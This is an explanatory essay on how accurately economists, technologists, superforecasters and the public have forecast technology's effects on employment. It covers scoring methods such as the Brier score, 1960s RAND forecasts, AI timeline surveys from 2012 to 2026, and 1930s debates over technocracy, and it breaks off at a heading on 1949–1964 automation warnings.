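# How well experts and the public have predicted technology's effects on jobs

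## What a forecast about technology and jobs claims, and how it can be scored

For about two centuries, economists, engineers, government statisticians, journalists and the workers whose jobs were in question have tried to predict what new machines would do to work. The central fear is technological unemployment, the joblessness that arises when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. Artificial intelligence has revived this fear. In May 2026 the Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago's business school, asked US economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. Weighted by the economists' confidence, almost two-thirds of the answers were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than one in ten agreed (Chicago Booth Review, *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market*, 2026). The public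 is less hesitant, with 71% of the 3,488 US adults in a June Pew Research Center survey expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next twenty years (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

Judging whose past predictions about machines and jobs have held up, those of economists, technologists or the public, takes some work because forecasts that seem to disagree can both be right. Pew asked about the number of jobs over twenty years, and the Clark Center asked about the unemployment rate over ten. If AI removed jobs and the people who had held them retired instead of looking for new ones, the public would be right about the number of jobs, and the economists who expected no great rise in unemployment would also be right.

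### Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" covers people who know different things. Economists study how firms, wages and employment respond when the cost of doing something falls. Technologists (engineers, computer scientists and technology executives) know what machines can do now and may have a good idea of what machines will be able to do next, but have no special training in how employers will react. Official forecasters, such as the staff of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, publish projections for industries and occupations. Superforecasters are people of any occupation whom researchers select for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Lay forecasts come from members of the public or from workers with no professional expertise in technology or labour economics, though these workers may know better than academics which tasks in their workplace a machine could take over.

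Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put the same questions to 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They chose the groups for their "complementary forms of expertise", which seems right, since economists are close to laypeople when they predict the year a robot will fold laundry, as are roboticists when they forecast the unemployment rate. They also found more disagreement within groups than between them. "Economists predicted" therefore nearly always means a median forecast, or the forecasts of whichever economists a journalist contacted.

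### The claims inside a jobs forecast

The listing for a 1978 BBC programme about the microprocessor, reprinted in Chicago Booth Review, began with driverless tractors and unstaffed warehouses that had "already arrived". It went on to productivity gains that would "cost millions of jobs" and ended with "the widespread unemployment to come". These are three separate claims, and any of them could be true without the next. The table separates seven such claims, using an invented example of software that translates contracts.

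| Claim | Invented example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By 2030 the software translates a contract as well as a professional | A test of the software |
| Adoption | By 2035 half of all law firms use it for most contracts | A survey of firms |
| Gross displacement | It removes 20,000 translating jobs | A count of posts that firms cut or left unfilled because of it |
| Net employment effect | The economy has fewer jobs than it would have had without the software | An estimate of what would have happened otherwise |
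| Change in an occupation | There are fewer translators in 2035 than now | Occupational statistics |
| Job quality | Translators earn less per hour | Data on pay and hours |
| One's own job | "I will lose my job" | Following the same worker over time |

A capability forecast concerns what a machine can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Karger and colleagues told their respondents to separate capability from use, because regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting new systems into old organisations can all delay use. The adoption lag is the time between a machine being able to do a task and employers widely using it. A technologist who ignores this lag can correctly predict what a machine will be able to do and still be decades wrong about its effect on jobs. Even capability dates depend heavily on the question asked. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers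 whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the same survey's estimate for "full automation of labor" was 2116.

Gross displacement is the number of jobs a technology removes, and the net employment effect is the number it creates minus the number it removes. Chicago Booth Review quotes Eric Maskin, a Harvard economist on the Clark Center's panel, who was sure that AI would remove many jobs but thought nobody could yet tell how many it would add. The net effect is the hardest claim to check because nobody can observe the economy without the technology. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, experts who imagined very rapid AI progress expected the US labour force participation rate (the share of adults working or looking for work) to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They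 attributed only about half of that fall, around ten million jobs, to AI. Even if the rate does fall to 55%, that figure won't show how much of the fall AI caused.

The same people can also give different answers about different claims. More than half of the Clark Center's economists agreed that within ten years AI would damage the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, but most took no position on unemployment. Workers also separate the country's prospects from their own. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US poll from March, 70% of adults thought AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports a similar Gallup figure, with 27% of US workers worried that technology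 could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. These views are compatible. If AI removed one job in ten and created few, the 70% would be right, and so would most of the workers who felt safe.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster who attaches probabilities to events is well calibrated if the events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, those given 20% about 20% of the time, and so on. The usual summary measure of accuracy comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. In its common modern form the Brier score is

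B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, complete certainty in the wrong direction scores 1, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's original formula also counted the error on the event's not happening, so for yes-or-no questions it gives exactly double.)

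Suppose four forecasters estimate, for each of ten occupations, the chance that employment will fall by more than a fifth within ten years. Employment then falls that much in two of the ten.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Working | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 80% for all ten | (2 × 0.04 + 8 × 0.64) / 10 | 0.52 |
| No change | 0% for all ten | (2 × 1 + 8 × 0) / 10 | 0.20 |
| Base rate | 20% for all ten | (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 | 0.16 |
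| Selective | 60% for three, including both that shrank; 10% for the other seven | (2 × 0.16 + 1 × 0.36 + 7 × 0.01) / 10 | 0.075 |

The no-change forecaster easily beats the alarmed one and is right about eight occupations in ten, despite knowing nothing about any of them. The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but neither forecast helps a young person choose a trade. Calibration alone is not enough, because only the selective forecaster can tell the occupations apart.

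Weather forecasting provides a real example of the no-change forecaster. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts for eighteen regions of the United States. According to figures in CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, 96.6% of 2,803 forecasts were correct. A critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. But that method would have missed all 51 tornadoes, including the 28 that Finley predicted.

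As with the tornado, someone who always denies that mass technological unemployment is coming will have a good record for as long as it doesn't happen, and the record won't show whether they understood labour markets or just denied it out of habit. A hundred forecasts of one country's unemployment rate in one year are also not a hundred separate tests, because they all depend on the same outcome. *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (Manski, 1989) describes the extreme case, in which a single event decides the outcome for everybody and the observed frequency can only be zero or one, whatever the true probability was.

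### Why most old predictions have no score

Brier's formula can be applied to almost none of the historical forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. Many were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 study predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks how many services count as many, and whether a machine that can only pass IQ tests would qualify. By contrast, a 1987 forecast that 52.0% of German women aged 15 to 64 would be in registered employment in 1990 can be checked. Forecasters also usually didn't state how confident they were, so their calibration can't be judged. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed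 50% certainty, but overconfident if they claimed 90%.

Even clear forecasts cannot always be verified. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study that Muehlhauser commissioned, Mullins (2018) judged 761 of 769 forecasts from 16 documents clear enough to assess, but could verify only 435. Economic forecasts did worst of the six subject areas. As early as 1977, a joke among forecasters advised giving the audience a number or a date, "but never both", which protects the forecaster from being proved wrong.

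An exposure score rates how much of an occupation's work a technology could do, which is not a forecast of job losses. Many readers nonetheless took the best-known one, the estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerisation, as a prediction that those jobs would disappear. Other figures are predictions, but only under a condition. The fall in participation to 55% is predicted for a scenario of rapid AI progress, to which the economists in the same survey gave a 14% chance. If progress is slower, their figure cannot be scored as right or wrong. Forecasts of joblessness also usually depend on the assumption, often unstated, that governments and central banks will do little about it.

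A warning can also help prevent the outcome it predicts. If a report persuades a government to pay for retraining, or persuades school-leavers to avoid a trade expected to decline, unemployment may stay low partly because people believed the report. But anyone whose warning didn't come true can offer this defence, so it should count only if there is evidence that somebody acted on the warning and that the action was large enough to affect the outcome.

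### Poll shares and probabilities

Polls are the surviving record of what the public expected, and often of what economists expected too. If 60% of respondents say that machines will eliminate jobs, that is the share who answered yes, which can differ from the probability they assign to it. Manski worked out how much a yes-or-no answer can reveal in the best case, where people know the true probability given their information and say yes when it exceeds 50%. Even in that case, if everyone puts the chance at 51%, everyone says yes and the result is 100%.

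The 60% who say yes hold probabilities between 50% and 100%, and the other 40% hold probabilities between 0 and 50%. The average probability could therefore be anywhere from 0.6 × 50% = 30% to 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%. Manski notes that the same reasoning applies when economists are asked whether unemployment will rise.

Real respondents can fall short of the best case. Manski checked the method against a survey of Americans who finished high school in 1972. Of the men who said in autumn 1973 that they expected to be working a year later, 80% were. Only 16% of those who expected to be taking a vocational course were doing so, although under the theory at least half should have been.

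Answers on verbal scales are also hard to score. The General Social Survey, a long-running US study, asks people whether they are "very likely", "fairly likely", "not too likely" or "not at all likely" to lose their job in the next year. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, cites experiments in which people attached quite different meanings to such phrases. Worry is an even less direct measure of probability, because a worker with a mortgage may sensibly worry about a one-in-ten chance of losing their job.

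Polls also differ in wording and horizon (the date by which the predicted change should have happened). Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly eight in ten US adults in a Bentley University and Gallup poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years. In a Pew poll, 71% expected the same over twenty years, though Pew's figures also include 14% who were not sure. Such polls can show whether a majority picked the right direction.

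### Collections of old predictions

Much of what people believe about this record comes from lists of quotations, and Muehlhauser observes that both sides of the debate over long-range forecasting choose anecdotes that suit them. Lists about jobs lean toward failed alarms. In *Can We Predict the Jobs & Skills Needed for the AI Era?*, written for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, Thierer (2023) collects such alarms, including a 1963 *Life* magazine cover that announced a "point of no return for everybody". His main advice to policymakers is to remove barriers to "economic dynamism". The quotations may all be genuine, but such a list can still mislead. Suppose experts issued a hundred alarms and a hundred reassurances, and 30 of each turned out wrong. A list of the 30 failed alarms would make alarms look unreliable without showing that reassurances failed just as often. Failed reassurances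 are also harder to collect, because they tend to concern one trade or one town and seldom make a magazine cover.

Selective choice of dates can also distort a comparison. Thierer compares an official projection that US manufacturing would lose 814,000 jobs between 2014 and 2024 with an actual gain of 620,000 between 2011 and 2021. The second period starts and ends three years earlier than the first, so the gain does not test the projection. Some groups also have an interest in raising alarm, including unions that want protection and firms that want their product to sound powerful.

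### Rules of comparison

Given all this, the following rules apply from here on.

- Each prediction counts only for the claim it made. A correct date for a machine's ability earns nothing on unemployment.
- Brier scores appear only where forecasters stated probabilities. Elsewhere the test is direction first, then size and timing. For timing, Mullins offers a reasonable allowance of 30% of the horizon either way, so that a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 passes if the event came between 1997 and 2003.
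- The standard to beat is a lazy forecast, either "no change" or "the recent trend continues".
- A conditional forecast counts only if its condition came about, and an exposure score does not count as a forecast of job losses.
- Quotations show what people said. They do not show how often people of that kind were right.
- One group ranks above another only where both answered much the same question at about the same time. Scored contests between experts and lay people meet that standard, but there are few of them, so most rankings drawn from the older record can only be tentative.

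## When machines would be able to do the work

Most predictions of technological unemployment include a forecast of what machines will be able to do, because a machine cannot replace anyone until it can do some of their work. Since the 1960s, experts have been predicting when machines would gain such abilities, and in the last decade researchers have asked the public for similar predictions.

### The RAND forecasts of 1964

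In 1963 the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that worked largely for the US military, began asking experts what the next fifty years would bring. Gordon and Helmer (1964, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*) approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. They split the experts into six panels, one of them on automation, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart. This was a Delphi survey, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. Panel members first proposed developments, then gave the probability that each would happen in successive periods. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each person thought the chance would reach 50%, and published the median of those years. Each panel returned only 14 or 15 questionnaires a round on average, so the dates are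 based on few people's answers.

The feedback brought answers closer together but did not necessarily make them more accurate. Within a few months, the science panel's median date for the widespread use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 in the next round and finally to 1983. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question during the study because they suspected that its ambiguity explained part of the disagreement. Even so, a shift of 67 years shows that the panel's estimate was not firm.

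The table compares some of the automation panel's dates with what happened.

| Development | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of office work and services displaces 25% of the workforce | 1975 | Did not happen; US clerical employment grew through the 1970s |
| Automated searching of legal information | 1975–79 | Early; the Lexis service opened in 1973 |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1975–79 | About forty years late |
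| Widespread automatic decision-making by management | 1979 | Not by then |
| Widespread robot servants and refuse collectors | By 2000 | Still not widespread in 2026 |
| Machines that score above 150 on IQ tests | By 2000 | Not by then; machines could handle such questions well only in the 2020s |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | By 2010 | Driverless taxis in some cities in the 2020s; no automated highways |
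| International agreements that share out the wealth from automation | 2024 | None |

A median date of this kind implies an even chance that the item will arrive by then, so about half of a well-calibrated panel's items should arrive on time. On a generous reading, the automation panel achieved this for the twelve items it dated to the 1970s. But some of the dates were wrong by many years, especially for work that needed language or judgement, and the panel did worse on items it dated to the 1980s and 1990s. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a RAND retrospective, lists automated translation among the predictions that came true, but it came true so late that a translator who left the work in 1964 because of it would have given up a whole career unnecessarily.

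RAND's experts expected thinking machines and robots too soon, but they underestimated population growth. They projected a world population of eight billion in 2100, and Bauman notes that it had already reached 7.8 billion by 2020.

The office item combines predictions about capability, adoption and displacement, so it could have been wrong even if computers in 1975 had been able to do a quarter of all office work.

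Almost all the panel thought unemployment from automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, but most believed countermeasures would prevent severe disruption. Panel members then rated ten such measures for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood of being carried out. New types of employment and retraining came near the top on all three, and laws to protect household and service jobs from automation came last. The ratings were highly correlated, so people may have judged a measure likely because they liked it.

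### Simon, Kahn and Wiener

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, went further than the panel when he predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Machines were far from this in 1985, and in 2026 they still cannot do most of a plumber's work. But Simon did not expect mass unemployment to follow. He was right about employment despite being badly wrong about machines, which is a good reason to score the two claims separately.

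Professional futurists fared little better. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research group, listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each forecast, and they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the best rated, and human hibernation was among the worst.

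Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that imply probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they put everything on the main list above 83%. If they gave each of the 100 innovations on the main list a 90% chance, their Brier score was about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance. The grading is imperfect, since some forecasts were vague and the judges often disagreed. Nobody asked other experts about the same list in 1967, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener did worse than their contemporaries.

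### Experts and lay people in 2017 and 2018

Half a century later, experts had become more cautious than non-experts. In early 2017 Walsh, in *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment*, asked three groups when computers would be able to carry out most professions as well as an ordinary person. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, the 849 respondents were 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news site that publishes articles by academics. Their median answers were as follows.

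| Chance that computers can do most professions | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

Walsh also asked which of 70 occupations were likely to be at risk of automation within two decades. Robotics experts picked 29 on average, AI experts 31 and readers 36.5. People who expected capable machines sooner also tended to pick more occupations. The groups differed most on professional work.

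| Occupation | Experts who thought it at risk | Readers who thought it at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Economist | 12% | 39% |
| Electrical engineer | 6% | 33% |
| Technical writer | 31% | 54% |
| Civil engineer | 6% | 30% |

Walsh concluded that society might have more time to adapt than the public feared, and that the public might need to lower its expectations about the speed of progress. But the readers he surveyed were an unusual sample of the public. Of those who answered, 85% had a degree, and they had reached the survey through an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players. The article also discussed the well-known estimate that about half of jobs were at risk, which probably affected the readers' answers.

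A broader sample gave even earlier dates. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults on when machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that this would happen by 2028, so the poker article can't fully explain the readers' early dates.

### How researchers' dates moved

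Surveys of AI researchers go back more than a decade, but they differ in their respondents and questions. Müller and Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013, which they present in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger series. AI Impacts explains that "high-level machine intelligence" in that series means AI that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) collects results from the series and from a separate 2019 survey.

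| Year asked | Respondents | What machines could do | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people working in AI | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2017 | Walsh's AI experts | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| 2019 | Machine learning researchers | Almost all human tasks | 2060 |
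| 2022 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |

The apparent early jump from 2040 to 2061 is probably due in large part to who answered. Walsh points out that 72 of the 170 people in the first survey had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. People who spend their careers trying to build such a system may well expect it soon. Of the conference attendees approached, 64% completed the survey, compared with 31% of everyone approached.

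The drop between 2022 and 2023 is more informative because Grace and colleagues asked nearly the same question both times. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Researchers' median date had barely changed in the previous six years, but it moved thirteen years earlier in that one year. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, changed their forecast on a similar question even more, from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. Both groups seem to have changed their minds after seeing what the new systems could do, which is sensible, but it means they had foreseen little about those systems when they gave their earlier dates.

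The researchers' answers were not consistent either. In the 2023 survey, they gave a date of 2116 for "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. This was much later than their date for machines that could do every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 2022 survey had the same inconsistency, with a median date of 2164 for occupations.

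The results also depend on analysts' judgement. Respondents gave a few pairs of years and probabilities, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. A difference of a year or two between surveys therefore means little, but a shift of thirteen years is harder to attribute to these choices.

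### Forecasts that have come due

None of the median dates in the table has arrived, but researchers also gave dates for narrower abilities. The 2,778 respondents in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download and fine-tune a language model by itself. As of 2026, coding agents can do this sort of work, so those forecasts were reasonable or slightly late.

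AI progressed in mathematics much faster than researchers expected. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

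Forecasters who answered a few months later did better, though they didn't expect anything so soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a recurring survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving it 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes. The median expert was right to think it more likely than not, but a 60% chance spread over fifteen years implies only a small chance in the first two.

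Todd, a writer on AI who also answers the panel's questions, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, and experts had underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months. Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too slow. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

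This is good evidence that most forecasters were too cautious about AI in 2025, but it's weaker than the number of questions suggests, because many of the misses stem from the same acceleration in progress after 2024. Todd explains that forecasters in early 2025 could not tell whether the faster trend would last, and that Todd's own estimates often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Assuming that the most recent trend would continue would have produced more accurate forecasts. Most of the same forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment by now. Simon had also been right about jobs, despite expecting machines to improve far faster than they did.

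That reversal makes it hard to correct experts' dates with a simple rule. Someone who learned from the 1960s to add a few decades to every expert forecast would have been badly wrong about mathematics in 2024, but household robots are still behind the forecasts made in 1964. Experts' dates have been both too early and too late, and how far off they were depended heavily on the kind of work.

### What the groups expected in 2026

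*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the same panel's answers to new questions in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful desk tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' forecast was wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

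The panel also made forecasts about software, which can be compared across all three groups. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. Experts expected models to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. All three groups expected the task length to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026. METR recorded three hours and six minutes for one model on May 8, before the survey closed.

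Since the previous summer, superforecasters' average forecast of AI's importance to society in 2040 had risen by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. Todd ranks superforecasters among the slowest groups in 2025, but by spring 2026 they were ahead of the experts on software.

People who work at an AI company expect even more. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. These last two figures concern different jobs. Many people at an AI company write software, which AI does well, so a nurse who gives a lower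 answer may be just as well informed.

The two groups do not seem to disagree much about labour markets. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, adds that the public and the staff held similar views of what AI can do today. They disagree mainly about what it will be able to do next. Staff may know more about that than outsiders, but they also chose to work at a company whose value depends on it, and the survey doesn't show whether their answers reflect knowledge or enthusiasm. In Todd's comparison, company leaders' predictions for the past eighteen months were the most accurate, which is some evidence for knowledge.

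The most aggressive recent forecast comes from specialists outside the companies. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep the AIs that do its research than the best human team working without AI. This forecast covers only one occupation, so both it and the panel's date of 2050 for every desk occupation could be right. But that would require AI's abilities to spread very slowly from AI research to other desk work, and Lifland and colleagues expect them to spread quickly.

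### Did the public know something in 2017?

If AI can do most professions by the 2040s, the readers in Walsh's survey will have predicted this more accurately than the AI experts. The panel's current expert date of 2050 is halfway between the readers' 2039 and the AI experts' 2061. The questions differ, since the newer one excludes physical work and sets a higher standard for other work. But forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress, so it would be rash to keep treating the readers' date as a misunderstanding for experts to correct.

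The readers' choice of occupations offers some evidence of insight. Across all 70, they were only about nine percentage points more likely than experts to call an occupation at risk, but the gap was 20 points or more for economists, engineers, lawyers, marketing specialists and physicians. Readers were thus especially more worried than experts about professional desk work, where AI has since advanced fastest. But they may have underestimated the difficulty of jobs they had never done, since few readers of a news site know what a civil engineer's work involves.

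The later evidence does not fit the idea that the public generally guesses early. In 2026 the public's predicted date for machines to do eight-hour software tasks was seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'. The evidence also does not fit the idea that the public has lasting insight, because a public with better foresight than the experts in 2017 should not have been among the groups that expected the slowest progress in 2025. However, the surveys used different samples, and the later questions were narrower.

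I suspect the type of question matters most, but we can't tell from the surveys. When people are asked when machines will match humans, they may answer from a general impression of AI that comes as much from films as from research. When they are asked how long a software task a model will complete, they are given a number for today's performance and may keep their forecasts close to it. A proper test would ask the same people both kinds of question. Until someone does that, the public should get credit for its early dates if they prove right, but those dates give little reason to trust its next one.

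### Dates still to come

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 2027 | AI researchers in 2023: 10% chance of machines that beat humans at every task |
| 2027 | Lifland and colleagues: a superhuman AI researcher is likely |
| 2028 | US adults in 2018: 54% chance of machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks |
| 2028, 2030 and 2037 | Superforecasters, experts and the public in 2026: eight-hour software tasks |
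| 2030 | 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults: AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery |
| 2037 | Walsh's three groups: occupations at risk |
| 2039, 2061 and 2065 | Walsh's readers, AI experts and robotics experts: even chance that computers can do most professions |
| 2047 | AI researchers in 2023: even chance of machines that beat humans at every task |
| 2050 | Median expert in 2026: AGI, if it comes this century |

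The outcomes will provide little evidence about the accuracy of some of these forecasts. Walsh's readers gave a 10% chance that computers would be able to do most professions by 2026. The year is ending without such computers, but the forecast implied a 90% chance of that. The 54% forecast for 2028 is so close to even that its Brier score will be about 0.21 if the machines arrive and 0.29 if they don't. The software question should show sooner which group forecast better. In October, Todd thought models were on track for six-hour tasks by the end of 2026. If they are, even the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 may be too late.

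## Predictions of mass unemployment from mechanization and automation, 1930 to 1970

Forecasting total employment requires a theory of the economy as well as a prediction about machines. Americans argued over such forecasts during the Depression and again from about 1949 to 1966, when computers and automatic controls began to enter factories and offices. Both times, some experts predicted that machines would leave millions permanently out of work.

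### Technocracy and its critics

In the early 1920s, people worried about a shortage of workers. The economist Harry Jerome began the study that became *Mechanization in Industry* (Jerome, 1934) to find out whether machines could replace the immigrants whom new laws were keeping out. By the end of the decade, business was brisk but many people were out of work, and "technological unemployment" had become a common phrase. Output per factory worker had grown by 3.8% a year since 1919, compared with 1.7% before the First World War.

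The Depression then drew public attention to Technocracy, a movement of engineers led by Howard Scott, who were surveying American industry from offices at Columbia University. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* puts unemployment in the winter of 1932–33 at 25% or more, and membership of the technocracy clubs at up to 250,000. According to Time's *Science* column, the technocrats calculated that if factories returned to their 1929 production, half of the 12 to 14 million unemployed would still have no work. They also thought the country could produce everything it required if each worker worked 660 hours a year, or about 13 a week. The cover of The Technocrats Magazine (1933) presented a choice between "thirty million out of work in 1933" and an income of $20,000 for every family.

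Other engineers rejected technocracy, according to the headline of Science News' *Organized Engineers Repudiate Technocracy* (1933). Economists were scornful too. In The Harvard Crimson's *Technocracy Scored by Mason as Nations*, the Harvard economist Mason cited reports that the technocrats had exaggerated the growth in steel output per hour twentyfold. But Mason did not dismiss the fear of unemployment, because he thought the economy was less flexible than in the nineteenth century and might not reabsorb displaced workers as easily.

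Economists disagreed about whether new jobs would replace those lost to machines. Paul Douglas argued in 1930 that when a machine makes a product cheaper, customers or owners spend the savings on something else, which creates equivalent jobs elsewhere. Hans Neisser traces this argument back to the classical economist McCulloch in an article that the EconoSpeak blog excerpted in 2014. Alvin Hansen replied that rigid wages and similar obstacles could delay the new jobs and, under some conditions, prevent them altogether.

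Jerome's evidence, from several hundred factories and building sites, shows how the same facts could sound alarming or harmless. In an invented example, 100 workers make 1,000 units in 1927, and 150 workers make 6,000 units in 1929. Making 6,000 units at the old rate would have taken 600 workers, so one could say that better methods displaced 450. Making the original 1,000 units at the new rate would have taken only 25 workers, so one could also say that they displaced 75. Yet the industry employed 50 more people in 1929 than in 1927. For real tyre makers between 1922 and 1929, the two calculations gave 35,888 and 13,215 displaced workers.

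Writers on the subject also liked to cite spectacular machines. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress* mentions one in Chicago that made 40,000 bricks an hour, when a man had once made 450 in eight hours. Most of the changes that Jerome recorded were much smaller. Over 60% of the 356 labour-saving ones saved fewer than ten workers each.

For manufacturing as a whole, Jerome cites an estimate by David Weintraub that higher productivity had made 32 of every 100 workers unnecessary between 1920 and 1929, and that growth in output had created work for 27. Reabsorption took about eighteen months when no recession interrupted it, and the people hired were not always the people who had lost their jobs. In studies that followed displaced workers, about half or fewer earned as much in their new jobs as in their old ones. Jerome concluded that mechanization caused real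 hardship and temporary unemployment, but found no convincing evidence that it would create an ever-growing number of permanently unemployed people.

The magazine's figure of 30 million unemployed was more than double the standard estimate for 1933, which is about 13 million. The technocrats' claim that 6 to 7 million people would be unemployed if production returned to its 1929 level was fairly accurate. Industrial production regained that level in 1937, when 7.7 million people were unemployed by the standard estimate, or about 5 million if people on government relief projects are counted as employed.

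They explained it less well. The labour force grew by nearly five million between 1929 and 1937, so unemployment would have risen even if no factory had bought a new machine. By 1948, unemployment was below 4%, although soldiers had returned from the war and industry was more productive than ever. This fits Jerome's view much better than Scott's.

### Warnings about automation, 1949 to 1964

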